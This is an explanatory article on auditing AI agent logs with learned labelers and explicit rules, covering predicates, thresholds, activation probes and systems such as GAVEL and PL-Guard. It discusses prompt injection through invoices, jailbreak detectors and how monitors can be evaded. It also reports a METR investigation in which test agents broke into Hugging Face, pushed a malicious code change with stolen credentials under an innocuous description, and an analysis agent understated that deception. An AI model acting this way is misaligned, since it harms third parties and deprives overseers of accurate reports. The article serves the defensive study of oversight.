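# Auditing AI agents with learned classifiers and explicit rules

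## What a classifier-and-rules auditor does

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It might open a file, query a database or send a payment, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, treats an agent's behavior as a sequence of observations, plans, tool calls and outcomes. The agent's log, which research papers also call a trace or a trajectory, records its inputs, outputs and tool calls. An audit checks a log against stated rules, usually after the agent has finished, while a monitor does this as the agent runs.

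A classifier-and-rules auditor splits the work between two programs. The first is a trained model that turns the raw log into simple facts, such as "this message approves the payment". The second applies explicit rules to those facts to determine whether the agent broke a policy. The model makes mistakes, and its outputs are often uncertain. Because the second program doesn't check the facts it receives, an error in reading the log can produce a wrong verdict even when the rules are correct.

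Auditors can hardly avoid some automation, because people cannot read many of these logs unaided. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files there. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and found the results hard to spot-check because both the logs and the agents' reports on them were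 difficult to interpret.

### One log and two rules

A much smaller log, in which an agent in an accounts department takes five steps, can illustrate the parts of an auditor. The auditor's trained model gives each of three statements about those steps a score between 0 and 1.

| Step | Entry in the log | Statement from the trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads an invoice for $14,000 | The invoice contains an instruction to the agent | 0.6 |
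| 2 | The agent asks a manager for approval | | |
| 3 | The manager replies: "Looks fine, go ahead once the order number checks out" | This message approves the payment | 0.7 |
| 4 | The agent opens the purchase order | | |
| 5 | The agent pays the invoice | The payment departs from the assigned task | 0.6 |

The organization has two rules. Rule A requires human approval before any payment above $10,000. Rule B forbids payments that result from instructions planted in outside text. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives a rule much like Rule A as an example of what a finance company might require of an agent. Rule B guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document or web page that the agent will read. Xu lists injection through retrieved content among the main security risks of agents, and payments among the irreversible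 actions that should trigger extra verification or human confirmation.

Both rules refer to predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "is a payment", "is above $10,000" or "approves the payment". A fact asserts a predicate of a particular step: step 3 approves the payment. The component that produces facts is the labeler. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a function

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ

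where I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O the set of its possible outputs, (I × O)⁺ any non-empty sequence of input-output pairs, and 2ᴾ the collection of all subsets of the predicate vocabulary P. In words, the labeler takes the history up to a given step and returns the predicates that hold there. Their definition admits almost any mechanism: a trained classifier, a prompted language model, a unit test, a human reviewer. It takes the whole history because a single entry may show too little. "Looks fine, go ahead" approves a payment only if the message before it asked about a payment.

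Some facts can be checked without a trained model. The tool call records the name of the payment tool and the amount of $14,000 as exact fields, so ordinary code can compare 14,000 with 10,000. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) builds this distinction into a system for legal decisions. The expert who writes a rule marks each of its elementary conditions as either computable by code from structured records, such as whether a limitation period has run out, or requiring a language model to interpret text. Von Cossel wants as few of the second kind as possible, because a language model can give different answers on different occasions.

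The rule engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. A simple rule engine needs each fact to be either true or false, so the auditor sets a threshold and counts every fact that scores at or above it as true. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The labeler reads the text of the manager's reply, together with the request that preceded it, and outputs the fact "step 3 approves the payment" with a score of 0.7, which is above the threshold. When the rule engine reaches step 5, it finds a payment of more than $10,000, searches the earlier steps for an approval, and finds one at step 3. It then returns the verdict that this payment satisfies Rule A, along with a witness, which is the set of steps and facts that led to the verdict. Here the witness consists of steps 3 and 5, the amount and the approval. A human reviewer can use it to go straight to the manager's reply and decide whether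 it really is an approval.

Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a program that returns a verdict on the first step of the log, then on the first two steps, and so on. Each verdict is violated, satisfied or not yet decided. Any monitor can therefore serve as an auditor if someone replays the log through it. For the payment in the example, Rule A stays undecided through step 4 because the agent has not yet paid anything.

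Rule B is harder to express because the log does not record why the agent paid, so the auditor estimates two other facts instead. If the invoice contains an instruction to the agent and the payment departs from the assigned task, the rule engine concludes that the payment resulted from the planted instruction. Both facts score 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 the payment satisfies Rule A but violates Rule B. Raising the threshold to 0.75, with the same log and rules, makes both of these facts false, along with the approval that Rule A requires. The payment then violates Rule A because it counts as unapproved, but it no longer violates Rule B.

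The 0.7 also combines two kinds of doubt, which a single score cannot separate. The manager agreed on the condition that the order number checked out, and the log shows that the agent opened the purchase order but does not show that the numbers matched. It is unclear what the manager meant, which is a question of interpretation. It is also unclear whether a conditional yes counts as approval, a policy question that whoever defined the predicate should have settled in advance.

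### Why the work is divided

One reason to use a labeler is that rules alone handle vague language poorly. Von Cossel recalls an early project at Imperial College that rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Critics replied that legal language has an open texture, meaning its terms are vague and depend on context, and that symbolic reasoning has no good way to handle that. Office messages have the same problem. A rule that searches the log for the word "approved" misses "Looks fine, go ahead" and accepts "not approved yet".

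A language model can handle such sentences, and it could also do the whole audit. Used this way, it is called an LLM judge: it reads the log and the policy and gives the verdict itself, without a separate rule engine. It needs no vocabulary of predicates and can catch conduct that nobody thought to define. However, it reads the evidence and applies the policy in one step, which makes its errors hard to trace. Suppose an LLM judge clears the payment in the example under Rule A. It may have taken the manager's reply for an unconditional yes, misread the amount, or overlooked the requirement that approval come first. It may also have reached the right answer for a bad reason. The reviewer can ask it for an explanation, but *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that explanations fitted to an opaque model after the fact may not reflect the logic that produced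 its decision. With a classifier-and-rules auditor, the reviewer can test the two steps separately. If the facts in the witness are wrong, the labeler made a mistake. If they are right but the verdict is wrong, either the rule is wrong or the labeler missed a fact elsewhere in the log.

METR found a case in which a judgment about whose approval counts got mixed into an account of what happened. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A rule that requires human approval settles whose approval counts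 before anyone reads the log. However, METR did not run a rule engine on these transcripts, so it is unknown whether one would have done better, and someone would first have had to choose the predicates.

In law, von Cossel describes a similar fault called "scope drift", in which a language model that should decide whether a post is illegal ends up deciding whether it is offensive. To prevent this, he limits the model to yes-or-no questions about single elements of the offence (does the post incite hatred, is the target a protected group) and combines the answers with fixed logic. On German hate-speech law, this raised precision, the share of flagged posts that met the legal test, from 0.34–0.49 under unconstrained prompting to 0.80–0.86. But a social media post is far simpler than an agent's log, because it has no sequence of actions and nothing that corresponds to the "earlier" in Rule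 A.

*FormalJudge* (2026) applies the argument to agents. It argues that language models cannot reliably judge complex composite behavior but can reliably answer atomic yes-or-no questions, whose answers formal logic can then combine. In its example, an agent must book a trip within a budget and, if the traveler flies, start the hotel stay on the day of arrival. The agent keeps to the budget but books the hotel for the wrong day. An LLM judge might overlook a one-day mismatch, but a program that compares the two dates will catch it. The claim that models reliably answer atomic questions deserves more caution than the claim that they cannot reliably judge composite behavior. "Does this message approve the payment?" is an atomic question, yet the labeler in the running example gives its answer only 0.7.

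An auditor can also separate reading from judging without a rule engine. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a writer model reads each log once, without seeing any policy, and writes a short factual ledger. A reader model later receives the ledger and one policy, and returns a verdict with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A 12-billion-parameter reader did at least as well with narrative ledgers as with full logs on all eight policy sets tested, and significantly better on four. This suggests that separating the two steps helps even without formal rules. An organization that adopts a new policy after an incident can also check the existing ledgers instead of rereading all its old logs. An auditor with fixed predicates can avoid rereading only if the new rule uses predicates that the labeler has already applied. For example, if "newly added supplier" was not among them, the labeler would have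 to reread the raw logs before the auditor could apply a rule about payments to such suppliers.

People can inspect explicit rules and trace them to their source. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for deciding legal eligibility in which a language model drafts rules from statutes and official guidance, and a constraint solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetical conditions, applies them to each applicant. Each rule includes a reference to the clause it came from, so anyone who disputes a decision can trace it back to the text of the law. Because the model drafts the rules before any case arrives, a person can correct its errors in advance.

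None of this makes the labeler more accurate. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their auditing algorithm is sound: when it returns "violated", no continuation of the log could satisfy the rule, and when it returns "satisfied", no continuation could violate it. The proof assumes that the labeler never assigns a wrong predicate or misses a relevant one. They add that it may be hard to list all the relevant predicates or to turn a vague requirement into a formula. In the running example, the proof guarantees that "Rule A is satisfied" follows from "step 3 approves the payment", but not that the labeler was right to infer the approval from the manager's sentence, which is the only step in doubt.

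### Where the design comes from

Dividing the work between a learned classifier and rules is a form of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn patterns from data with symbolic systems that reason with explicit rules and concepts. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus trace this approach to the early ambitions of AI and argue against the view that larger models alone will bring reliable reasoning. Researchers had already used the same division to detect events in sensor data, with a network to recognize simple events and rules to recognize the patterns they form.

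Guo and colleagues use "neuro-symbolic auditing" to mean the ability to inspect, verify and correct a system's internal reasoning. This is more demanding than examining a log, and the audited system itself must have symbolic parts. A classifier-and-rules auditor can treat the agent as a black box, and only the auditor's own rules have to be readable.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems into six patterns, roughly by how tightly the neural and symbolic parts fit together. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting equipment failure, restates them. In the pattern called Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic problem solver calls a neural network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, for example, uses neural networks to guide its search through possible Go moves. In Neuro | Symbolic, a neural network converts raw input, such as image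 pixels, into a symbolic data structure that a reasoning system then processes. Two of the tighter patterns are Neuro_Symbolic, which turns rules into templates for structures within the network, and Neuro[Symbolic], which places a reasoning engine inside the network.

The auditor in the running example follows Neuro | Symbolic, because the labeler processes the whole log first and the rule engine works only on its output. This classification is arguable. Von Cossel classifies his own very similar design as Symbolic[Neuro], because the rules control the process and call the language model for one narrow question at a time. An engine that calls the labeler on demand can save work. If the invoice had been for $9,000, the engine could have applied Rule A without checking whether the manager approved it. An auditor that labels everything in advance produces many labels that no rule will use,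 but it also stores facts that later rules can use.

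## Turning log text into facts

Ordinary code can read some facts from exact fields in a log, such as the payment amount in the running example. A person or a model has to interpret text to determine other facts, such as whether the manager approved the payment, whether a file contains personal data, or whether an invoice contains an instruction meant for the agent.

### Facts that code can read

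Exact fields can support fairly demanding rules. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme. The policy names Acme as the only permitted payee and requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays. It also stores the result in a variable, so that a short Python function can compare the proposed payment with what the agent read. A language model writes the policy beforehand, but the check only compares stored values. The check blocks payments to the wrong vendor and payments of invented amounts.

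*LedgerAgent* (2026) applies 28 predicates of this kind to agents in airline, retail and telecom settings. One checks that a flight came from an earlier search result before the agent adds it to a reservation. The benchmark *VAKRA* (2026) tags every tool call with the type of source it consulted, so code can check whether the agent used a forbidden one. A run that used a forbidden source fails even if its final answer is correct.

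A designer should prefer facts that code can compute exactly when they are available. Code gives the same answer every time, needs very little computing power and no threshold, and when it is wrong, someone can find the faulty line. It is also harder to manipulate. An instruction to the agent hidden in an invoice might affect the output of a language model used as a labeler, but it cannot change the result of a numerical comparison. Sometimes an organization can replace a judgment with an exact fact by changing how people work. For example, managers could approve payments by pressing a button that records their name and the payment number, so that nobody has to interpret a message such as "Looks fine, go ahead".

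Code can also search free text for patterns, which gives repeatable but not always correct results. In *AgentLTL* (2026), one predicate holds if every file path, function and similar item named in the agent's final answer appeared in a file that the agent had read. Regular expressions, which are text search patterns, find these names in the answer. They also match ordinary words such as "import" and "return", so the predicate needs a blocklist to remove those words.

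*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies far more heavily on patterns. The system monitors conversations for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model past its safety rules, and has no trained parts. It uses 52 text matchers to find evidence and six more to relate pieces of evidence to each other. On three sets of test conversations, it caught 91 to 98 percent of those marked as violations or attacks and raised false alarms on 3 to 11 percent of the others. These figures measure the accuracy of the final verdicts, not of the individual facts. The matchers also reflect known attacks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could study the published rules and adapt.

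### What the labeler needs to see

For the remaining facts, the auditor needs a labeler that can interpret language. The labeling function L receives the whole log up to a given step because the latest entry alone is not enough, as the manager's reply at step 3 of the example log shows. If h₃ is the log up to and including that reply, then L(h₃) contains "approves the payment" at a threshold of 0.5.

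Now suppose that at step 2 the agent had asked whether it could postpone a delivery, and the manager had replied in the same words. Call this log h₃′. The reply no longer approves a payment, so L(h₃′) should not contain the predicate. A labeler given only the last step receives the same input for both logs, so apart from random variation it gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them however capable the model is.

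Alamdari and colleagues contrast this with conventional software monitoring, where the monitor can observe every relevant property directly. For agents, the latest input and output are enough only in the simplest cases, such as when the output names the action the agent takes.

By definition, L also receives nothing after the step it is labeling, although an auditor has the finished log and could use step 5 to label step 3. Li and colleagues impose the same restriction, so a later message can add facts at its own position but cannot change earlier ones. If the manager writes the next day that the reply was never meant as approval, the auditor records a new fact and leaves step 3 as it was. The restriction lets a live monitor and a later audit reach the same verdict on the same log, but it also prevents the auditor from using hindsight, which would sometimes correct a misreading.

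A labeler can use a summary of the history instead of rereading the raw log at every step. Two of the 15 predicates in SpecGuard summarize earlier turns, and one records that an earlier turn established the goal the user now refers to. A summary may even work better than the full log. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether an agent's tool use complied with a policy. When the classifiers were given the correct policy, they did better with structured descriptions of the decision than with raw trajectories.

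Most labelers compute a score before they return a set. If s(p, h) is the score of predicate p after history h, and θ is the threshold, then

L(h) = { p ∈ P : s(p, h) ≥ θ }.

Labelers differ mainly in how they obtain s.

### Three ways to get a score

A small classifier can learn the scores from examples. People mark which steps approve a payment, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the marks. The classifier then runs quickly over long logs and uses little compute, but every new predicate needs new examples.

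*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains an event classifier using only whether each whole run succeeded or failed, with no labels on individual steps. A language model first writes a parser that splits each step into fields such as tool, arguments, result and status. The parser then stays fixed, so later scoring needs no language model. A second program turns each record into word weights, and a small trained layer assigns the record to one of several event types. These types group steps in ways that help predict failure, but they have no predefined meaning and different actions can share a type, so an auditor can't use them to write Rule A.

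Huang and colleagues also measured how much performance their failure predictor loses when a classifier reduces text to a few event types. A version that received the word weights directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher on average across four agent benchmarks. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model ranks runs headed for failure above the rest. The loss is modest, but these event types were learned for the same task they were tested on. Predicates that a person chooses for a policy might discard more information.

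A prompted language model needs no training examples. The auditor describes the predicate in words and asks for an answer in fixed fields, such as true or false, the step number and the words that support the answer. A rule engine can read these fields directly, and code can confirm that the quoted words occur in the log. Alamdari and colleagues used a simpler prompt. They gave the model a text and some propositions, and asked whether the action uses the named item or performs the named action. For some propositions they added examples to the prompt. A true-or-false answer includes no confidence score. The auditor can ask the model for one, but the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text.

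Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, instead take the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next token. PL-Guard checks a chatbot's replies against a safety policy. For each predicate, its prompt contains the user's request, the reply and a description of the predicate, and asks for exactly one token, True or False. If q_T is the probability that the model gives to True and q_F the probability that it gives to False, the score is

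p = q_T / (q_T + q_F).

Suppose a model reads the manager's message and gives True a probability of 0.56 and False 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens, such as "Yes" or "The". The score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. The score would also be 0.7 if the model gave True 0.007 and False 0.003, with 99 percent of the probability on other tokens. Dividing by the sum hides this difference, which might have shown the auditor that the model had not understood the question.

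The formula can be simplified further. A language model computes a raw score z for every possible token and converts it to a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of such terms over all tokens. That sum appears in both q_T and q_F, so it cancels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_T − z_F)).

The score therefore depends only on the model's raw score for True minus its raw score for False as the next token after this prompt. A difference of about 0.85 gives a score of 0.7.

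If the score were calibrated, about 70 percent of the facts that receive 0.7 would be true. The formula doesn't ensure this. A model can learn to score one of the two words much higher than the other even where it is often wrong, and rephrasing the predicate can change the gap even when the log stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues state that their scores "are not calibrated" and suggest adjusting them against labeled examples in future work.

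The method takes fairly little compute, because each predicate needs only a token or so of output and all the predicates share most of the prompt. When Chatterji and colleagues went from 4 to 24 predicates, the average time for a complete pass, including writing the replies, rose from about 26 to 32 seconds. The auditor does need access to token probabilities, which PL-Guard gets by running a 14-billion-parameter model locally.

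### How often labelers are right

Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six prompted language models labeled logs from agents in three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks, an agent plans deliveries of 20 packages with one truck. In TextWorld it prepares a meal, and in ScienceWorld it carries out a task with a thermometer. The correct labels came from code that reads the simulation's state at each step.

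| Labeler | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the 95 percent confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.01. On TextWorld, the smallest model made far more errors than the others. On IPC-Trucks, model size made almost no difference, and every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong.

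Alamdari and colleagues do not explain the IPC-Trucks result, but their prompt and rules suggest a reason. The TextWorld and ScienceWorld rules mostly concern details given in the action itself, such as taking a knife, opening a door or looking around. Several IPC-Trucks rules also depend on the state of the truck. For instance, the first storage area must be empty when the agent loads a package into the second. Whether it is empty depends on all the earlier loading and unloading, which can't be determined from the action "load package 7 into area a2". The labeling prompt appears to include only the current action. If so, a larger model has no more information about the truck than a smaller one, just as no model could tell h₃ from h₃′ by the manager's reply alone.

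This explanation is an inference, which one could test by adding the truck's contents to the prompt and seeing whether accuracy rises. The models may instead have evaluated some propositions by different criteria than the reference code, or they may all have defaulted to the same answer. An auditor would not need a language model for these labels, since code that tracks the truck can produce them exactly.

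Accuracy can also overstate how well a labeler detects rare events. Only one of the five steps in the running example could be an approval, so a labeler that never reports an approval would still be right about the other four and score at least 80 percent. For a predicate like this, an auditor learns more from the share of real approvals that the labeler finds and the share of reported approvals that are real.

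The high scores on TextWorld and ScienceWorld may not carry over to office work, where people write indirectly and leave things out. Huang and colleagues used more realistic logs from agents that browse websites, serve customers and work in a terminal, covering 17 agent designs and 39 underlying models. But they measured how well the system predicted failure. They could not check the accuracy of its event labels, because the event types had no set meaning and so there were no correct labels to compare against. An organization that wants to know how well a labeler recognizes approvals in its own messages will probably have to label a sample of them by hand.

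### Choosing the predicates

The labeler can't give clear answers to unclear questions. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose these questions, or predicates, badly. A predicate can be so broad that it already contains the verdict, so the rules merely repeat the classifier's conclusion. Rule A would have this problem if it used the predicate "This payment was properly authorized." A predicate can also be so narrow that it captures only surface wording, as a search for the word "approved" does.

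They accept a predicate only if it passes four tests. The labeler must be able to determine it from the conversation so far. It must describe an observation, not a verdict. It must distinguish at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety. Several rules must be able to use it, with its supporting evidence attached. For example, they split "the model delivered harmful help" into separate predicates for whether the user has a harmful goal, whether the user requests a way to carry it out, and whether the reply has substance, gives procedural detail or effectively refuses.

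The same treatment helps with the manager's reply. "Approves the payment" could become four predicates: the sender has authority over this payment, the message agrees to it, the agreement has a condition, and the condition has been met. Rule A would then accept an approval if the first two hold and either there is no condition or the condition has been met. A labeler could be nearly certain that the manager agreed and that the agreement was conditional, although it gave "approves the payment" only 0.7. The other two predicates may not need a language model. The log records who sent the message, and code can check the condition by comparing the order numbers on the invoice and purchase order if both are in fixed fields.

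Splitting predicates can make them overlap. In SpecGuard, a reply that gives step-by-step instructions may satisfy three separate predicates: supplying procedural detail, naming a specific method and enabling action. This does little harm there, because the rules join these predicates with "or", so any one is enough. Overlap matters more when a rule engine works with probabilities. Suppose "gives consent" and "grants permission" both score 0.7 on the manager's reply. An engine that treats them as independent will calculate the chance that at least one holds as 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, even though both scores come from the same sentence. Scoring related predicates separately can also give inconsistent results. For example, "approves" and "rejects" could both receive 0.6.

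Adding predicates does not always help. Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of one safety policy, with 4, 8, 16 and 24 predicates, and tested them on 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests. From the 4-predicate version to the 16-predicate version, the share of unsafe requests that received harmful help fell from 2.0 to 0.5 percent, and the share of safe requests that the system wrongly refused or limited fell from 16.4 to 14.4 percent. The version with 24 predicates did no better. These differences amount to only three unsafe requests and five safe ones, so they are weak evidence for any particular number of predicates.

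The vocabulary also limits what the rules can express. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) make this point in *LogicGuard* about agents that act in simulated homes and in the game Minecraft. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so they cannot include everything. For household tasks, they automated the choice, starting with the variables mentioned in the goals and safety constraints and adding others for changes seen in trial runs. They wrote the Minecraft variables by hand. An auditor could similarly start with the terms in its policies, then read a sample of logs for relevant events that those terms miss.

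A missing predicate can look like a labeling error. In one PL-Guard test, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The labeler scored "the request is harmful" at 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" at 0.107, and the system allowed the reply. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the failure to both the labeling and the choice of predicates, and propose new predicates for third-party records, user authorization, and procedural help. They also question the test's own label, because they consider the final reply, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, arguably safe.

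## Reading facts from a model's internal activations

An auditor that can run the agent's language model can get facts from the numbers the model computes while processing the text, as well as from the words and fields of the log.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Activations depend on the earlier tokens as well as the current one, so those at a manager's "go ahead" can differ depending on what the manager was answering. A single number rarely corresponds to a recognizable concept, but some combination may be consistently higher when the text contains, say, a threat.

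A probe is a small classifier for detecting such combinations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to learn what information a model's layers contain, and later adapted them into safety monitors. Tsatsos (2026) describes the simplest kind in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The developer picks a layer, records its activations x for a few hundred labeled examples, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b. The probe's raw score is w · x + b. Replacing z_T − z_F with this raw score in the formula for PL-Guard's score gives a number between 0 and 1.

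Suppose a layer had three numbers instead of thousands, and at the end of the manager's reply they were 2, −1 and 0.5. A probe for "approves the payment" with weights 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 and an offset of 0.05 gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.85, which corresponds to a score of 0.7. The rule engine can use this score just as it would use a text labeler's. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

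### How GAVEL works

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete monitor from activations and rules. It defines 23 predicates, called "cognitive elements". Some are instructions to the user (to click a link, to provide information). Others are tasks (creating content, building trust), behaviors (threatening, posing as a human) or topics (taxation, personal information). One token can have several elements or none.

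To train a labeler for these elements, they had GPT-4.1 write short example texts for each one. For "threaten", an example might be "You will regret this unless you pay me." When the monitored model read these sentences, its activations matched the element only weakly. They therefore put each sentence in a prompt of the form "Think about making threats while revising the following", and recorded the activations as the model wrote its revision. This made the elements easier to classify. However, the labeler is trained on activations from a model that was told to think about threats, and it must later recognize threats when the model has had no such instruction.

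Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens. For every token, Rozenfeld and colleagues take the attention outputs from a run of middle and later layers and join them into one list. In Mistral-7B, the model they used most, layers 13 to 26 worked best. GAVEL detected 95.5 percent of misuse cases on average with attention outputs, compared with 82.3 percent with hidden states.

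A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running state as it moves through a sequence, then processes these lists in segments of five tokens. It returns 23 scores between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so several elements can score highly together. In about half of the dialogues that Rozenfeld and colleagues analyzed, several scores passed their thresholds, although each training example had only one element marked. This does not establish that all the labels were right.

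The next step combines the scores over a window of the last N tokens. For each element c, the presence vector at token t has the entry

sₜ[c] = 1 if c reached its threshold at any token in the window, and 0 otherwise.

In most of the experiments the window covered the whole conversation. The rules are Boolean formulas over this vector. The one for phishing, in which someone tricks a victim into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, is

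create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information).

Suppose a user asks for an email and the model writes the text below. The scores are invented, and every threshold is 0.5.

| Text the model writes | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is the email you wanted" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Your account is locked" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
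| "Click the link below" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "and enter your password" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

After the second line, only "create content" is present, so the rule is false. The third line adds "click" and the rule fires. "Create content" scores only 0.4 on that line, but it remains present because of the earlier lines. The witness consists of the rule and the tokens that set its elements to 1, which Rozenfeld and colleagues display as colored text.

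Whoever maintains the policy can change the formula without retraining anything, if the elements it needs already exist. Mistakes in the formula are also easy to see. For example, Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote "grant" in a human-readable version of the phishing rule where the formula has "provide", which is a different element in their vocabulary.

For users who want an adjustable alarm instead of a yes or no, the paper also scores rules that require several elements together by taking the geometric mean of the element scores. Two elements at 0.8 and 0.9 give √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85, while 0.05 and 0.9 give only 0.21, so one missing element lowers the score sharply. The score ranks conversations by suspicion and is not a probability of violation. If the scores of 0.8 and 0.9 were calibrated and independent, the probability that both elements were present would be 0.72.

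### What a window over the whole conversation loses

The presence vector records that something occurred, but not when, how often or what it was connected to. Suppose an assistant drafts a birthday invitation for a user and, an hour later, tells the same user to click a button in the settings menu. "Create content" and "click" are both present, so the phishing rule fires. A shorter window would separate the two events, but it could miss a romance scam, where the model builds trust long before it asks for money.

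Rule A of the running example shows what happens to order. In terms of presence, a violation is

payment above $10,000 AND NOT approval.

In the example log, the approval comes at step 3 and the payment at step 5. If the agent had paid first and the manager had approved afterwards, the final presence vector would be the same, and an auditor that checked only this vector would find no violation in either log. GAVEL checks its rules as each token arrives, so it would flag the early payment because no approval was present yet. But once one approval sets the entry to 1, the entry stays at 1 for the rest of the log, so every later payment passes the check, including payments the manager did not know about. Fixing this requires rules that refer to the order of events, which a later section covers.

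The vector also doesn't record who did something. If the agent writes "approved", a carelessly defined element will count that as approval. GAVEL partly addresses this in its vocabulary by defining "click" to mean that the model instructs the user to click. An auditor could likewise define an element as "a manager approves" and take the sender from the log.

Long logs also make mistakes more likely, because one wrong score above the threshold, at any of thousands of tokens, sets an entry to 1 until the conversation ends.

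### What the tests found

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three types of scam. For each kind they had 150 misuse dialogues, 50 of which they set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. In the racism category, for example, the harmless dialogues included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse dialogues that a detector flags and the share of harmless dialogues that it doesn't flag.

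| Detector, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Activation classifier trained on whole categories | 0.92 | 0.07 |

All figures are averages over the nine categories. Llama Guard 4 is a text classifier from Meta with its own list of prohibited content, which did not include all nine policies, so its 0.93 is respectable. Comparing GAVEL with the category classifier is more informative about the design, because both use the same model's activations. They differ mainly in that the category classifier learns "phishing" directly, while GAVEL builds it from smaller elements. The category classifier raised false alarms on 35 percent of the harmless dialogues related to phishing, while GAVEL raised almost none.

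This advantage disappeared when Rozenfeld and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogueSum. GAVEL's false-alarm rate was 0.088 on UltraChat and 0.008 on DialogueSum, while the category classifier's was 0.03 and 0.00. GAVEL's rate on UltraChat is about one false alarm in every eleven conversations, which would overwhelm reviewers if real violations are rare. Its near-zero rate on the related dialogues also varied between experiments. The main results give 0.00 for both racism and e-commerce scams, but the comparison of attention outputs with hidden states gives 0.09 for racism and 0.14 for e-commerce scams.

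One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the example texts that trained the labeler and the dialogues that tested it. GPT-5 checked the dialogues, but that doesn't make them resemble what people write. Tests on outside data only partly address this concern. An automatic tool created new elements and rules for three existing benchmarks, and the resulting detectors caught 76 percent of the phishing cases, 97 percent of the political ones, and 91 and 98 percent in two categories of hate speech. These results are hard to interpret because Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100 percent.

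GPT-4, used as a text-only judge, performed about as well as GAVEL on the original dialogues. Averaged over the nine categories, GAVEL caught 94 percent of the misuse in this comparison, with false alarms on 1 percent of the harmless dialogues. When given the rule definitions, GPT-4 also caught 94 percent, with false alarms on 6 percent. Without the definitions, it caught 92 percent and raised almost no false alarms.

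Most of GPT-4's false alarms came from dialogues about elections. GAVEL's rule for this topic is "create content AND electoral politics", which a neutral voting guide also satisfies. When given this rule, GPT-4 flagged 30 percent of the harmless dialogues. Without the rule it flagged none of them, but it caught only 66 percent of the propaganda. GAVEL used the same broad rule and caught 99 percent, with 1 percent false alarms. Perhaps its "create content" element responds to something narrower than the name suggests, in which case someone who reads the rule will misunderstand what the system detects.

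On a subtler task, in which a model promoted a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice, GAVEL caught 73 percent of 250 dialogues and the GPT-4 judge caught 24 percent. Both had false-alarm rates at or below 1 percent. Rozenfeld and colleagues also found GAVEL more robust than GPT-4 when someone tried to disguise misuse, but they leave attempts to avoid the cognitive elements themselves to future work.

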